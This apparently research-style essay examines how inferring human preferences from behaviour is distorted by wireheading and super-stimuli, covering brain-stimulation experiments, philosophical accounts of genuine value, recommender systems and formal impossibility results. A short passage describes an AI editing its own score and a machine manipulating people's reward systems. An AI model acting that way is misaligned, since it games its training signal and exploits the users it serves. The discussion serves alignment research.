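# Distinguishing wireheading and super-stimuli from genuine values when inferring human preferences from behaviour

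## Wireheading, super-stimuli and the inference of preferences

Preference inference tries to work out what people value from what they do. Economists infer preferences from purchases. Researchers in artificial intelligence (AI) want machines to infer them too, because nobody can write out in advance everything a machine should consider when acting on a person's behalf. This is difficult because people also do things they do not value, or value far less than the time they spend on them suggests.

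Suppose two people each spend three hours every night on one activity. One watches short videos on a phone and the other practises the violin. An observer who knows only this can conclude only that each of them could probably have done something else, and that something drew them strongly enough each night that they didn't. The hours don't show whether either person is acting on a value or a craving. The viewer may live far from home and be watching clips from there, and the violinist may hate the instrument and practise out of fear of a parent. Even if the violinist does act on a value and the viewer on a craving, a system that counts hours will rank the two activities as equals and try to supply more of both.

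A person's *considered value* is what they would endorse after informed reflection. *Temptation* is the part of an option's influence on choice that does not come from its considered value. The choice to spend an evening watching videos may well reflect both. *Hijacked behaviour* is behaviour driven by a reward process that no longer matches what the person values on consideration. People often disagree about whether a given case qualifies, so it is useful to start with cases that hardly anyone disputes.

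### Human wireheading

*Human wireheading* means producing reward in a person's brain directly, by electrode, drug or similar means, without the events that normally cause it. The idea goes back to an accident in 1953 at McGill University in Montreal, where James Olds and Peter Milner were stimulating a region of the brainstem involved in arousal in rats. *Brain Stimulation Reward*, Shizgal's review of the research that followed, recounts that one of Olds's electrodes missed its target and ended up in the base of the forebrain, and that rat kept returning to the spot where it had received the current. In Olds's own account, reprinted in HedWeb's *James Olds*, the experimenters could steer the rat to almost any place in the box by rewarding each step with a small shock. After withholding food for a day, they put it on a T-shaped platform with mash at both ends and delivered the current halfway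 down the right arm. The rat stopped at the halfway point every time and never went on to the food.

Olds and Milner (1954), in *Positive reinforcement produced by electrical stimulation of septal area*, announced that electrical stimulation of the brain could reinforce behaviour. Olds (1958), in *Self-Stimulation of the Brain*, reported how often rats stepped on a pedal to deliver the current themselves. A pedal that delivered no current got about 25 presses in the first hour, because it sat under the only opening in the box, and five or fewer an hour after that. When the pedal did deliver current, the rate depended on where the electrode was: around 200 presses an hour at the front of the forebrain, often 5,000 in the rear of the hypothalamus, and as many as 7,000 at one site in the midbrain. One rat pressed more than 2,000 times an hour for 26 hours, slept, and went back to the same rate.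 Valenstein and Beer (1964), in *Continuous opportunity for reinforcing brain stimulation*, left a rat with the equipment for 20 days. It averaged 29.2 responses a minute and showed no sign of stopping when they ended the test. Shizgal notes that when rats could eat only in a chamber that also offered strong stimulation, they worked for the current and starved.

Follow-up tests counted against Olds's initial suspicion that the behaviour was merely a compulsion that a small bare box might produce in any animal. Hungry rats learned a maze to reach the pedal, and their first run of the day, before they had felt any current, fell from over 100 seconds on the first day to 12 on the fourth. Well-fed rats crossed an electrified grid to get a few more stimulations, and they put up with far more painful shocks to the feet than rats would endure for food after a day without eating. The behaviour was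 therefore flexible, and an observer who measured preference by effort or by the pain an animal accepts would have to rank the current above food. Insatiable appetite would not be a reliable sign of wireheading either. Olds found that some rats with electrodes further forward slowed down sharply in long sessions, and one that pressed 1,000 times in a single hour managed only 1,000 in a full day.

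People have done much the same. Portenoy, Jarden and colleagues (1986), in *Compulsive thalamic self-stimulation*, described a 48-year-old woman with an electrode in the right ventral posterolateral nucleus of the thalamus, a relay for bodily sensation deep in the brain. Her doctors were treating chronic pain, but she discovered that the stimulation also produced erotic sensations. Mind Hacks' *Erotic self-stimulation and brain implants* (2008) quotes the clinical description at length. She controlled the device with a dial rather than a lever, so there is no count of presses to compare with the rats'. She ran it continuously at 75 per cent of its maximum, with short bursts at full strength, and at the worst stage she did this "throughout the day". She neglected her hygiene and her family. She developed a chronic ulcer on the fingertip she used to turn the dial, kept going despite several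 episodes of disturbed heart rhythm, and tampered with the device to get more stimulation.

The psychiatrist Robert Heath fitted an earlier patient, known as B-19, with electrodes in a notorious study that also set out to change the man's sexual orientation. According to Scientific American's *New Pleasure Circuit Found in the Brain*, B-19 stimulated himself some 1,500 times in one three-hour session and protested when it ended. Two patients, both ill, cannot show how common such a response would be. Berridge and Kringelbach (2008), in *Affective Neuroscience of Pleasure*, also doubt that either patient got much pleasure from the current, which is one reason to distinguish wanting from liking.

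The woman at times begged for limits on her access to the stimulator, but each time she demanded it back soon afterwards. Both the pleas and the demands are behavioural evidence about her preferences. The demands fit with the hours she spent using the stimulator. The pleas were attempts at a *commitment device*, a restriction a person places on their own later choices, and they suggest a *meta-preference*, a preference about which preferences to have or act on. A log of the dial settings would have recorded her craving in detail but not her pleas.

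### Super-stimuli

A *super-stimulus* is an external stimulus that triggers an existing response more strongly than the natural stimulus the response evolved for. The concept comes from the Dutch biologist Niko Tinbergen, and his explanation of it starts from how little of an object an animal actually responds to. In Tinbergen (1948), *Social Releasers and the Experimental Method Required for Their Study*, he called the few features that count "sign stimuli". Herring gulls, for instance, will sit on wooden eggs. The shape has to be right, but blue, yellow, black and white eggs worked equally well. (Red ones were an exception, since gulls throw red objects out of the nest.)

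These features also add up. A male grayling butterfly chases passing females in response to a combination of darkness, nearness and fluttering motion. Few males chased a white paper model that glided past. More chased it when experimenters painted it dark or made it flutter, and the two changes had about the same effect. The response doesn't depend on the object being a butterfly. If a response depends on the sum of a few features, exaggerating those features beyond their natural range may well produce a stronger response than the natural object does.

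Tinbergen and his students offered birds plaster dummy eggs, and most species preferred dummies that were larger, more strongly coloured and more boldly marked than their own eggs. In the best-known version, small songbirds tried to brood dummies so big that they kept sliding off. Tinbergen's pupil Gerard Baerends later replaced real eggs in a gull colony on the island of Terschelling with about 200 fake ones. According to the University of Groningen's *Baerends' eggs*, the gulls cared little about dots or colour and ignored flat eggs, but would do almost anything to retrieve a big egg with rounded edges. Their preference for larger eggs presumably did them no harm when all the eggs they encountered were real.

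The extension to people rests mostly on analogy. The psychologist Deirdre Barrett argued in a 2010 book that junk food exaggerates the sugar, salt and fat that were once scarce and worth seeking out, and that television exaggerates social signals such as laughter and smiling faces. Other writers say similar things about gambling and feeds of short videos. Nobody can test snacks or slot machines the way Tinbergen tested animals' responses to eggs. He could change one feature of an egg, hold the rest fixed and compare the result with the real thing, and he could breed animals that had never met the natural object. The closest human studies are of physical attractiveness, where researchers do vary one feature at a time, such as waist-to-hip ratio.

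Tinbergen's own work gives a further reason for caution. He confined the claim about sign stimuli to innate behaviour, and he thought learning made animals more selective. In one species of cichlid fish, a male reared alone would court a silvery ball, while males that had grown up among their own kind courted no dummy, however lifelike. People learn a great deal about food and entertainment before anyone observes them choosing. Food seems the most plausible of the human cases, because a taste for sugar and fat may well be innate. Gambling looks the least plausible, since it is hard to name the natural object that a slot machine exaggerates, and media fall somewhere between. Preference inference needs only the claim that people find some engineered products hard to put down, which is much safer than the claim that they do so for the same reasons as the gull.

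### Three uses of one word

Writers on AI use "wireheading" for three different things, which are easy to confuse. It can mean a human stimulating their own reward system, as the woman with the dial did. It can mean an AI taking over its own reward signal, as when a program trained to earn a high score finds a way to edit the score. Or it can mean an AI acting on a human's reward system, for example by learning which videos keep a particular person watching and serving more of them.

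An AI that edits its own score is a training problem, which could arise even with no human behaviour in the data. Wireheading in humans, by contrast, distorts inferences about what people value, because the behaviour of a person who wireheads is misleading evidence. A machine that acts on people's reward systems can create such evidence and then learn from it.

### Inferring preferences from choices

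The simplest way to infer values from behaviour is to assume that people prefer what they choose, an assumption called *revealed preference*. On that assumption, the viewer prefers videos to anything else they could have done that evening, and no further evidence is needed. Much of the technology industry makes a similar assumption when it treats *engagement* (observable use of a product, such as clicks, watch time or session length) as a measure of what users want.

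*Inverse reinforcement learning* is a more elaborate relative. In ordinary reinforcement learning a designer supplies a *reward function*, a rule that gives each outcome a number for how good it is, and a machine learns to act so as to collect a high total. The inverse problem runs the other way: given the behaviour, find the reward function the agent is pursuing. To solve it one needs some account of how the agent gets from rewards to actions. That process, rational or not, is the *planner*. A perfect planner always picks the option with the highest reward, and since no real person manages this, researchers commonly assume *noisy rationality*: people choose better options exponentially more often, with random error. In symbols, the probability of choosing option *a* is

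P(a) = exp(β·R(a)) / Σ exp(β·R(a′))

where R is the reward function, the sum runs over all the options a′, and β says how reliable the chooser is. At β = 0 choices are random, and as β grows the best option wins nearly every time.

Suppose the video-watcher also owns a violin, and over 100 evenings picks videos on 88 and the violin on 12. The odds are about 7.3 to 1, and the natural logarithm of 7.3 is about 2. With β set to 1, the observer therefore concludes that videos are worth about 2 units more to this person than the violin, and treats the 12 evenings of music as mistakes.

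Suppose instead that the violin is worth 1 unit more, and that the planner is biased because a phone already in the hand adds 3 units of pull to the videos. The net advantage of the videos is again 2, and the predicted split is again 88 to 12. Each pairing of a planner with a reward function that reproduces the behaviour is a *decomposition*, and these two differ on which evenings were mistakes. Choosing between them requires a *normative assumption* about what counts as a person's preference or mistake, which observation alone cannot supply. The noise in noisy rationality does not help to choose between them, because it allows for errors in all directions, whereas a super-stimulus biases choices in the same direction every night.

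Even careful observers can misread the preferences of creatures much simpler than humans. Tinbergen long believed that grayling butterflies were colour-blind, because the males chase paper models of any colour equally readily. When he tested them while they were feeding, they strongly preferred yellow and blue. His earlier observations were accurate, but they came from a single activity. A company that sees its users only inside one app is in much the same position.

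### What an observer can see

In wireheading, the current bypasses the receptors for taste, smell and touch, as Shizgal explains. It also leaves nothing behind in the body, which may be why the appetite for it does not fade as hunger does after a meal. An observer who can see the apparatus therefore has grounds for suspicion however often the animal presses, because it works all day without obtaining anything. Wireheading is much harder to detect without seeing the apparatus. Rats trade brain stimulation against food and water as smoothly as they trade food and water against each other, so a table of their choices would look like that of an animal that simply likes one more thing.

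A super-stimulus involves no direct intervention on the brain that an observer could find. The gull sees a real object and treats it as gulls normally treat eggs. The person with the phone picks from a menu, much as one picks a book, and gets something real in return, such as a joke, news or a recipe. Any extra pull is mixed with ordinary reasons for choosing, and nobody can tell from the choice how much each contributes. Drugs fall in between, since a person buys and takes them by ordinary choice but the substance acts directly on the brain.

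Showing that something is a super-stimulus doesn't settle whether a person genuinely values it. The anthropologist Pascal Boyer has suggested that music is a super-stimulus, exaggerating the features that draw people to speech. If Boyer is right, a violinist who plays for three hours a night is spending that time on a super-stimulus, but may still, on reflection, be glad of every hour.

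## Choosing what counts as a genuine value

Whether people are glad, on reflection, of how they spent their time is only one possible standard for judging whether they spent it well. An inference method needs some standard before it can treat any behaviour as a distortion of someone's values. Philosophers and economists have proposed several, and the choice between them changes which people a machine would try to help.

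Three cases bring out the differences. A smoker gets through a packet a day, has tried to stop many times and wishes the craving would go away. A gamer plays online for four hours most nights and is content. A third person hears of an implant that would deliver intense pleasure through an electrode for the rest of their life, with nurses to keep the body going, and asks to have it. (Suppose that the bliss is real, whatever B-19 felt.)

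The smoker is the least disputed of the three cases. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Personal Autonomy* reports wide agreement that addiction and brainwashing undermine a person's authority over their own actions. It calls the general line between such influences and ordinary motives "extremely elusive", and the other two cases illustrate the difficulty.

### Endorsing one's own desires

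The philosopher Harry Frankfurt proposed in 1971 that people differ from other animals in caring which of their desires move them to act. A first-order desire is a desire to do something, such as smoke. A second-order desire is a desire about a desire. Frankfurt focused mostly on one kind, the *second-order volition*, which is wanting a particular desire to be the one that moves you to act. He imagined a doctor who treats addicts and wants to feel their craving so he can understand them better, but doesn't want to take the drug. If the doctor said "I wish I wanted it", someone who gave him a dose in response would have misunderstood him.

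Frankfurt then compared three addicts with the same physical condition. The unwilling addict hates the craving, fights it and loses. The willing addict is delighted with it and would try to revive it if it faded. The third, whom he called a wanton, has no preference about which of his desires he acts on. All three might take the drug equally often, so an observer could not tell them apart from a record of their doses.

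By this standard, the smoker's behaviour is hijacked, because the smoker acts on a desire they don't want to act on. The electrode volunteer's desire for bliss qualifies as genuine, provided they want it to be the desire that moves them. The gamer resembles the willing addict if they have thought about those evenings and are happy to want them. If they have never thought about it, they have no second-order volition for an observer to find, however contented they are.

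The philosopher Gary Watson asked in 1975 why second-order desires should have any special authority. They are desires too, and a person could be as indifferent about which of them wins as the wanton is about first-order ones. Adding third-order desires only raises the same question about those. Frankfurt had foreseen this objection and answered that a decisive commitment ends the series. Someone who wholeheartedly wants to be moved by the desire to work has no need to ask whether they want to want that. Watson thought this answer was either arbitrary or a concession that the authority comes from the commitment and not from the order of the desire. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Personal Autonomy*, Frankfurt later appealed to a person's satisfaction with their motives, meaning an absence of "restlessness or resistance". This standard more readily counts the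 unreflective gamer's desire to play as genuine, but it might also count the craving of an addict who is too worn down to resist.

Frankfurt did not restrict the grounds for a second-order volition, so it can come from shame or a strict upbringing as easily as from good judgement. Someone raised to despise their own sexuality may sincerely want not to feel attraction, and a machine that always sided with the higher-order desire would help them suppress that attraction. All proposals to reweight urges using meta-preferences face this difficulty.

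Watson suggested looking for the aims and principles that a person would say, in a cool and honest moment, make up a good life. He thought most people ask which course of action is worth taking and seldom ask which desire they would like to have. He also warned that some desires colour judgement while they last. A smoker may say while lighting up that the cigarette is worth it, but disagree an hour earlier and an hour later.

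### What a fully informed person would want

Another way to discount shame and confusion is to ask what the person would want if they knew all the relevant facts and reasoned without error. Economists who favour "nudges", small changes in how options are presented, often use a similar standard. Richard Thaler and Cass Sunstein, who popularised nudges, count a decision as bad if the person would not have made it with full attention, complete information, unlimited cognitive ability and complete self-control.

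The smoker would presumably quit under those conditions. But most smokers already know that smoking is dangerous, so the result depends mainly on "complete self-control", which assumes that the wish to quit should control the urge to smoke and not the other way round. The gamer's verdict depends on facts nobody has, such as whether they would have loved singing in a choir. To be fully informed about the bliss, the electrode volunteer would have to know what it is like, and that knowledge might be enough to make anyone want it, in which case the information would have partly hijacked the volunteer's preferences.

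Edelman, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues (2025) argue in *Full-Stack Alignment* that someone has to decide what "full information" covers, and that a theory built only from preferences gives no way to decide. They think correcting preferences in this way always brings in outside judgements about what is good for people.

### Is there a rational person inside?

A deeper objection is that the informed person may have no definite preferences to discover. Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden (2016), in *Preference purification and the inner rational agent*, raise it against economists who treat inconsistent choices as mistakes and try to reconstruct what the chooser would have preferred without those mistakes. They argue that these economists picture a human being as a perfectly rational agent trapped inside a psychological shell, and that psychology gives no reason to believe in such an agent. Rational choice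 needs a psychological explanation just as much as error does, and nobody has shown that any part of the mind produces complete and consistent preferences on its own.

In one experiment, students who had just received a coffee mug wanted a median of $7.12 to sell it, while students choosing between a mug and money valued it at $3.12. The gap looks irrational, but it doesn't show which figure is the mistake. In a thought experiment, a cafeteria customer named Joe takes cake when the cake is at the front of the counter and fruit when the fruit is. SuperReasoner is Joe with perfect attention, information, reasoning and self-control, but the same feelings. Suppose that everything SuperReasoner knows about health and enjoyment still leaves the two options unranked. SuperReasoner feels drawn to whichever is at the front, and breaks no rule of reasoning by taking it. In that case, correcting all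 of Joe's errors would not make his choices consistent.

Reflection can settle such a question without uncovering an existing answer. The statistician Leonard Savage found that his choices broke his own axioms of rational choice. He preferred $500,000 for certain to a gamble offering a 10 per cent chance of $2,500,000, an 89 per cent chance of $500,000 and a 1 per cent chance of nothing. He also preferred a 10 per cent chance of $2,500,000 to an 11 per cent chance of $500,000. When he redescribed the gambles as draws from 100 numbered tickets, he saw that the options within each pair differed only on tickets 1 to 11, and in the same way. He changed his mind about the second pair and felt he had corrected an error. Changing his mind about the first pair instead would also have satisfied the axioms, and Infante and colleagues see no reason to think that the answer he reached was uniquely correct.

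Thoma (2020) calls the critique powerful, but it did not persuade the philosopher Daniel Hausman, one of its targets. He described a woman who cares about her health but goes on sugar binges and regrets each one immediately. In his view, it seems safe to say that she would skip the binges if she were rational, and this judgement relies only on her other attitudes, without assuming a hidden agent. Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden (2016), in *‘On the Econ within’*, replied that the example makes sense only if one does assume such an agent.

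Hausman's position can be made more precise by defining purified preferences as those of an imaginary version of the woman whose attitudes are coherent and who otherwise differs from her as little as possible. She intends to stay healthy, believes that this requires choosing fruit over cake, and believes the choice is hers, so coherence requires her to intend to choose the fruit. This definition doesn't require an inner agent, but it has trouble determining which preference to keep. She would also become coherent if she stopped caring about her health, just as the smoker would by giving up the wish to quit, and ruling out that change requires a reason beyond coherence.

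For preference inference, the critique is strongest when people care least about the choice. Infante and colleagues accept that some mistakes are uncontroversial, such as a household paying more than it needs to for identical electricity. The critique also applies less to the smoker than to Joe, because the smoker feels the conflict and complains about it. But a recommender system, software that picks what to show each user, often chooses between options like two comedies, and for many such pairs the user may have no considered value to recover. In those cases, a method that always returns a ranking will produce one that doesn't reflect any considered value.

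### Planning and impulse

An observer can also look for a wiser part of the actual person, rather than imagine a better-informed one. Many economic models divide a person into a far-sighted planner and an impulsive doer, and give priority to the planner's preferences. In a model of addiction by Douglas Bernheim and Antonio Rangel, which Infante and colleagues discuss, people reason about the future in a "cold" mode and respond automatically to cues in a "hot" mode. Other models treat addiction itself as rational planning. The smoker who throws away a packet on Sunday and buys another on Monday fits the division between planner and doer well. But the gamer also counts as a planner if they arrange their week around the game, and so does the volunteer, who may have saved for the operation for years. Planning shows that a choice isn't impulsive, but not that it reflects a genuine value, because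 people can also plan carefully around an obsession.

Even when people plan a week ahead, their appetite at the time can influence what they choose. Daniel Read and Barbara van Leeuwen asked workers to choose a free snack for delivery a week later. People who chose in the late afternoon, when most were probably hungrier, picked unhealthy snacks more often than people who chose after lunch, even when delivery was at the same time of day.

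Siding with the planner can also mean rejecting things people value. Watson pointed out that many of the best parts of life depend on appetite. Most people would feel a loss if someone abolished their hunger and fed them tasteless capsules, even though the capsules would make their diet much easier to plan.

### Experienced well-being and the experience machine

Someone who doubts all these accounts of wanting can measure how life feels instead. On this view, a life goes well to the extent that its moments feel good, added up over time. The philosophical version, hedonism, holds that nothing else is good for a person in itself. The smoker's wish to quit then matters only because of the distress it causes and the illness that quitting would prevent. The gamer's many pleasant evenings count in favour of gaming. Hedonism also implies that the volunteer made the best choice of all and that everyone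 else should do the same.

Robert Nozick gave the standard reply in 1974. He imagined a machine that could give people any experience they liked, such as writing a great novel or making a friend, while they floated in a tank with electrodes attached to their brains. They would believe the experience was real. Nozick thought most people would refuse to plug in for life, because they want to do certain things, not just feel as if they were doing them, and because they want to be a certain kind of person. The implant provides less than Nozick's machine, since it doesn't give people the illusion of having done anything.

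Hedonists can plausibly reply that people might refuse the machine because they distrust it or worry about their families, even when the story tells them not to, or because they prefer what they are used to. When the philosopher Felipe De Brigard asked people to imagine learning that they were already in such a machine, many chose to stay. Hedonists can add that caring about real achievement usually leads to good experiences, so people might well come to care about it for its own sake. Calling the volunteer's choice wireheading gives no reason against it, so a hedonist can also accept the result and say that the volunteer has understood something the rest of us haven't.

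Nozick's experience machine is better evidence about what people prefer than about what is good for them. People who would refuse the machine want something besides experiences, even if hedonists are right that getting it does them no good. A system meant to infer preferences has to record that preference. A system aimed only at pleasant experience would have reason to fit the implant in people who had begged it not to, unless a separate rule about consent prevented it.

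Experience is also hard to measure. When people judge how satisfied they are with their lives, the weight they give each part depends on what they happen to be thinking about. Infante and colleagues therefore warn that happiness data may depend on context as much as choices do.

### Refusing to draw the line

Robert Sugden would rather give up the search for true preferences. He proposes an "opportunity criterion" based on what people are free to choose, without any claim about the preferences behind their choices. Collins explains in *Robert Sugden's The Community of Advantage* that Sugden wants to base economics on contractarianism, roughly the idea of terms that people could agree to, instead of utilitarianism. Sugden addresses his advice to citizens who might want their choices respected, even when those choices are inconsistent, rather than to a benevolent planner who would need to know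 what is best for them.

On this view, the smoker should be able to buy both cigarettes and nicotine patches, and the gamer should be free to spend the evenings gaming. The implant is a harder case because permitting it adds one option now and removes nearly every option later. For a recommender system, the criterion would support easy exits and a choice of feeds, but it gives much less help in deciding what to show first. Thaler and Sunstein raised this problem with their cafeteria example, in which something has to go at the front of the counter and its position affects what people take. A system that avoids this judgement by putting the most-chosen item there is relying on revealed preference again.

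### "Evolution did not intend it"

The definition of a super-stimulus suggests a simpler test. Perhaps a behaviour is hijacked simply because it depends on a response that evolved for something else. Smoking, online games and brain implants would all count, since the responses behind them did not evolve for those uses.

Testing preferences by their evolutionary function would also rule out many things people value. Contraception separates sex from reproduction, which departs from evolutionary function about as directly as anything could, yet many couples have thought harder about using it than about almost anything else they do. Fiction would fail because it makes readers grieve for people who never existed, and music would fail too, if Boyer is right that it exaggerates features of speech. The test would also accept some preferences it shouldn't. A taste for revenge may well have helped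 some of our ancestors, but that doesn't make it one of a person's considered values.

Natural selection favours whatever leaves more descendants, but people can care about other things. Some philosophers go further and argue that the evolutionary origin of our values is a reason to doubt them. In *Evolutionary debunking and value alignment*, Dale and Saad (2024) illustrate the argument with a pill. Suppose you believe that baobab trees are native to Australia, and then learn that someone gave you a pill designed to make you believe it. The belief might still be true, but you have lost your reason for holding it. If selection shaped our values without tracking what is really good, we may be in the same position with them. These arguments are very controversial, and the most ambitious versions would undermine considered values along with cravings. We don't need them to reject evolved function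 as the test of a genuine value. It is enough that the function a desire evolved to serve doesn't determine what someone should want now. A mismatch with that function is still a reasonable clue about where to look for temptation.

### Acquired tastes

Many people dislike their first coffee but a year later enjoy a cup every morning. Many smokers also disliked their first cigarette. In both cases exposure created a desire, and the person's judgement before exposure conflicts with their judgement after it.

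Always trusting the earlier judgement would rule out most of education, including learning the violin, which takes years to sound good. But if the later judgement always wins, any product addictive enough to make its users endorse it would count as genuinely valuable. John Stuart Mill proposed comparing pleasures by asking people who have experienced both. For the implant, this would mean asking people who already have one, and presumably they would all favour it. A person's later judgements can also conflict with each other, as they did for the woman with the dial.

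Edelman and colleagues try to distinguish value changes a person would endorse from drift caused by pressure or manipulation. One test they draw from the philosophical literature is whether the new value repairs an error or omission in the old one. Someone who has come to love difficult music can often explain what they used to miss. A smoker can often say only that a cigarette relieves a discomfort, and smoking caused that discomfort. The test seems to sort these two cases correctly, but it favours articulate people. A gamer who plays beautifully may be unable to explain what is good about playing.

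Asking people about themselves can give them a new value. Brown (2026), in *Recommended Selves*, describes a lawyer who chose the profession to please her parents and really wants to paint. Brown allows that the wish may have formed only when a colleague asked whether she had always seen herself as a lawyer. That needn't make it any less hers, but an observer who asked the question shouldn't assume that the answer existed beforehand.

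### Richer models than preference

Brown uses the lawyer to explain *volitional alignment*, which turns Frankfurt's idea into a measure of authenticity: people are more authentic when they act on desires they reflectively endorse. Brown argues that recommender systems work against this because they learn from signals that carry little information about endorsement. Suppose someone skips one video and watches another for twelve seconds. This behaviour fits six different explanations. They may enjoy such videos and want more. They may have found it eye-catching but have no preference between the two. They may think it a waste of time and prefer videos like the one they skipped, or they may prefer some third kind. They may have hated it as they watched, or looked away because their spouse was talking.

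Brown reproduces a simplified formula for ranking posts. It adds the probability of a like, 3 times the probability of a comment and 10 times the probability of a share, then subtracts 10 times the probability that the post is clickbait. The subtraction is a small normative assumption, since someone decided that clicks on clickbait shouldn't count. The formula has no term for whether the user would endorse having seen the post.

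Volitional alignment has the same problems as Frankfurt's account, and Brown adds self-understanding as a second part of authenticity. In one example, a bisexual man in a long marriage to a woman notices how much LGBTQ+ content his feed contains, concludes that he behaves like a member of that community and decides to explore that side of himself. But the system may have shown him the posts only because he lives in the Castro, a San Francisco neighbourhood with a large gay population. In that case, his decision may still be a good one, but he made it partly because of a false belief about why he saw the posts. Brown therefore wants recommenders to show users why they see particular content and to give them more control.

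Other researchers doubt that preferences are the right basis for alignment at all. In *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024) criticise the assumption that serving someone means satisfying their preferences. They argue that people construct preferences from reasons and values, and may have no common scale for weighing those values against each other. They propose that an AI assistant follow the standards of a good assistant, which the people affected should negotiate. A good human assistant who knew that the smoker was trying to quit wouldn't keep restocking the cigarettes. It is less clear what, if anything, a good assistant should say to the gamer, so the people negotiating the standards would still have to solve part of the problem.

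Edelman and colleagues propose "thick models of value", which record how a person's values support one another and what justifies them, whereas a preference ordering records only a ranking. In one early method, a language model interviews people about hard cases, such as how ChatGPT should help a Christian girl who is considering an abortion. The interview is meant to identify what people would pay attention to when choosing, such as whether a reply is kind or supportive, rather than slogans like "pro-life". The method treats values as criteria that people use in choosing and that are more than a means to something else.

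That would help distinguish a wish for friendship from the scrolling that often replaces it. But Edelman and colleagues say the approach is still mostly theoretical. Their filter may also remove too much, because they list tastes, along with fads and addictions, as things to separate from values. The gamer may be able to explain those evenings only by saying they are fun, but that seems a good reason to spend an evening on something.

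The considered-value standard combines Frankfurt's standard with the informed one. Under it, the smoker's craving counts as temptation, while the gamer's desire to play counts as a genuine value unless the gamer regrets it on reflection. The volunteer's desire for the implant also counts if it survives reflection, which many people will find hard to accept. The standard must also allow for cases where reflection gives no answer, or where the answer depends on how the person reflects. The competing standards would require an observer to collect quite different evidence.

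| Target | What an observer has to measure |
|---|---|
| Second-order endorsement | Which desires the person wants to act on, and whether shame or pressure produced that view |
| Fully informed preference | What the person would choose after learning the facts and trying the alternatives, given some rule for which facts count |
| The planning self | Choices made in advance, and the person's state (hungry, tired, craving) when making them |
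| Experienced well-being | How each moment feels, including the after-effects |
| Opportunity, with no line drawn | Which options are open, and how easily the person can switch or leave |
| Thick models of value | What the person pays attention to when choosing, and why it matters to them |

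## Why behaviour alone cannot settle the question

Most of these standards require more than a record of what someone chose, but a system often has only that record. Suppose it covers 100 evenings, and the person spent 95 of them at a slot machine and five reading a book. With β again set to 1, the noisy-rationality calculation that put videos 2 units above the violin puts the slot machine about 2.9 units above the book (ln(0.95/0.05)).

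If the habit gets worse and the gambler reads on only one evening in 100, the estimated advantage rises to ln(99), about 4.6 units. The method therefore treats a stronger compulsion as a stronger preference. At β = 2 the advantage halves, but the slot machine still has the higher estimate at any positive β.

A good fit to the data does not justify the method. In *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, a survey of how economists and computer scientists infer preferences, Rawat and Rust (2026) point out that a model can reproduce any behaviour perfectly if the reward for each action is set to the logarithm of the probability that the person takes it. For the gambler, this gives ln(0.95) for playing and ln(0.05) for reading, which again differ by 2.9. In a simple choice like this one, noisy rationality only converts the frequencies to a logarithmic scale.

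Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) proved in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* that behaviour alone cannot reveal how rational a person is. We therefore cannot solve the problem by dropping the assumption that the gambler is nearly rational and letting the system learn their degree of rationality from the data.

### Every reward function fits

In their formalism, a person moves between states and takes an action in each. A policy π lists the action the person takes in every state. A reward function R gives each action in each state a number between −1 and 1, and a planner p turns a reward function into a policy. A decomposition is a pair (p, R) compatible with the person's behaviour, meaning p(R) = π.

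Armstrong and Mindermann give the observer a large advantage by assuming that it already knows the whole policy, including what the gambler would do in situations that never come up. Any doubt that remains can't come from a shortage of data. (The policy contains no randomness, but a state can include the person's entire history, so the rule can specify which five evenings go to the book.)

Their first theorem is that for every policy and every reward function, some planner turns that reward function into that policy. The one-line proof uses a planner that ignores its input and always produces the policy π. If π is the gambler's policy, this planner produces 95 evenings at the slot machine whether the reward function ranks reading above everything else or rewards only stamp collecting. Complete knowledge of the gambler's behaviour therefore rules out no reward function.

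A probabilistic observer faces the same problem. To judge how well a reward function explains the policy, it has to average over planners:

P(π | R) = Σ P(π | R, p) · P(p)

The last term is the probability the observer assigns to each planner before seeing any behaviour, and the behaviour cannot provide it. Armstrong and Mindermann compare this to David Hume's argument that facts about what is cannot imply what ought to be.

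A machine that acts despite this ignorance may do badly. Its *regret* is how much less reward its policy gets than the best policy would, measured by the true reward function. Armstrong and Mindermann borrow a bound from Tom Everitt and colleagues' work on corrupted rewards. For any policy the machine follows, there is a reward function under which its regret is at least half the largest regret that any policy could have under any reward function.

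Suppose an assistant drives the gambler to either the casino or the library. The worst possible loss is 2 units, which occurs when it picks a destination worth −1 and the other is worth 1. If it always drives to the same place, it risks the full loss. Tossing a coin limits the expected loss to 1, and no other rule guarantees a smaller one. This bound covers only the worst case, and how likely a large loss is depends on which planners and reward functions were plausible to begin with.

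### Why simplicity does not help

A planner that ignores its input is a strange explanation of anyone's behaviour. People in other fields usually deal with strange explanations by preferring simple ones, a principle called Occam's razor. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest computer program that produces an object. They describe three "degenerate" decompositions that are absurd but very simple.

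One pair combines the planner that ignores its input with a reward of zero for everything. Another combines a greedy planner, which always takes the action with the highest immediate reward, with a reward function that gives 1 to whatever the person does and 0 to anything else. The last negates both the greedy planner and its reward function, and the two negations cancel out.

The same reversal works on a sensible decomposition. Suppose the gambler really values reading more than gambling, but the slot machine's lights and near-misses usually overpower that preference. Reversing both the planner and the reward function gives a pair that predicts exactly the same behaviour. A machine would treat the gambler very differently depending on which of the five decompositions it adopted.

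| Decomposition | Explanation of the gambler | What a machine serving that reward would do |
|---|---|---|
| Planner that ignores rewards, zero reward | Wants nothing, and plays and reads by reflex | Anything, since no outcome is better than another |
| Greedy planner, reward for the actual policy | Wants exactly these evenings and never makes a mistake | Protect the habit |
| Negated greedy pair | Dislikes every choice they make and always picks the worst | Keep them from the slot machine on 95 evenings and from the book on five |
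| Sensible pair | Values reading more but gives in to the machine's pull | Help them read |
| Negated sensible pair | Values gambling more and tries to avoid what they value, but the machine's pull defeats the attempt | Drive them to the casino |

The negated sensible pair looks even worse when it covers a whole life. It implies that people who avoid burns and eat when hungry love burns and hunger but are very bad at getting them.

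To see why the degenerate pairs are simple, start with a program that produces any compatible pair, however sensible. One more step, applying the planner to the reward function, gives the policy. A few more symbols then turn the policy into any of the degenerate pairs, because these require only a zero, a search for the largest number in a list, or a couple of minus signs. If K stands for complexity, then

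K(degenerate pair) ≤ K(any compatible pair) + c

where c is a small constant. No compatible pair can be much simpler than the degenerate ones. By similar reasoning, a sensible pair and its negation differ in complexity by at most c.

Small differences in length can matter, since a typical simplicity prior halves an explanation's weight for each extra bit. But which explanation is longer depends on convention. Economists usually describe people as maximising a reward, while control engineers often describe systems as minimising a cost. In a programming language built around costs, the sensible pair might be the one that needs the minus signs.

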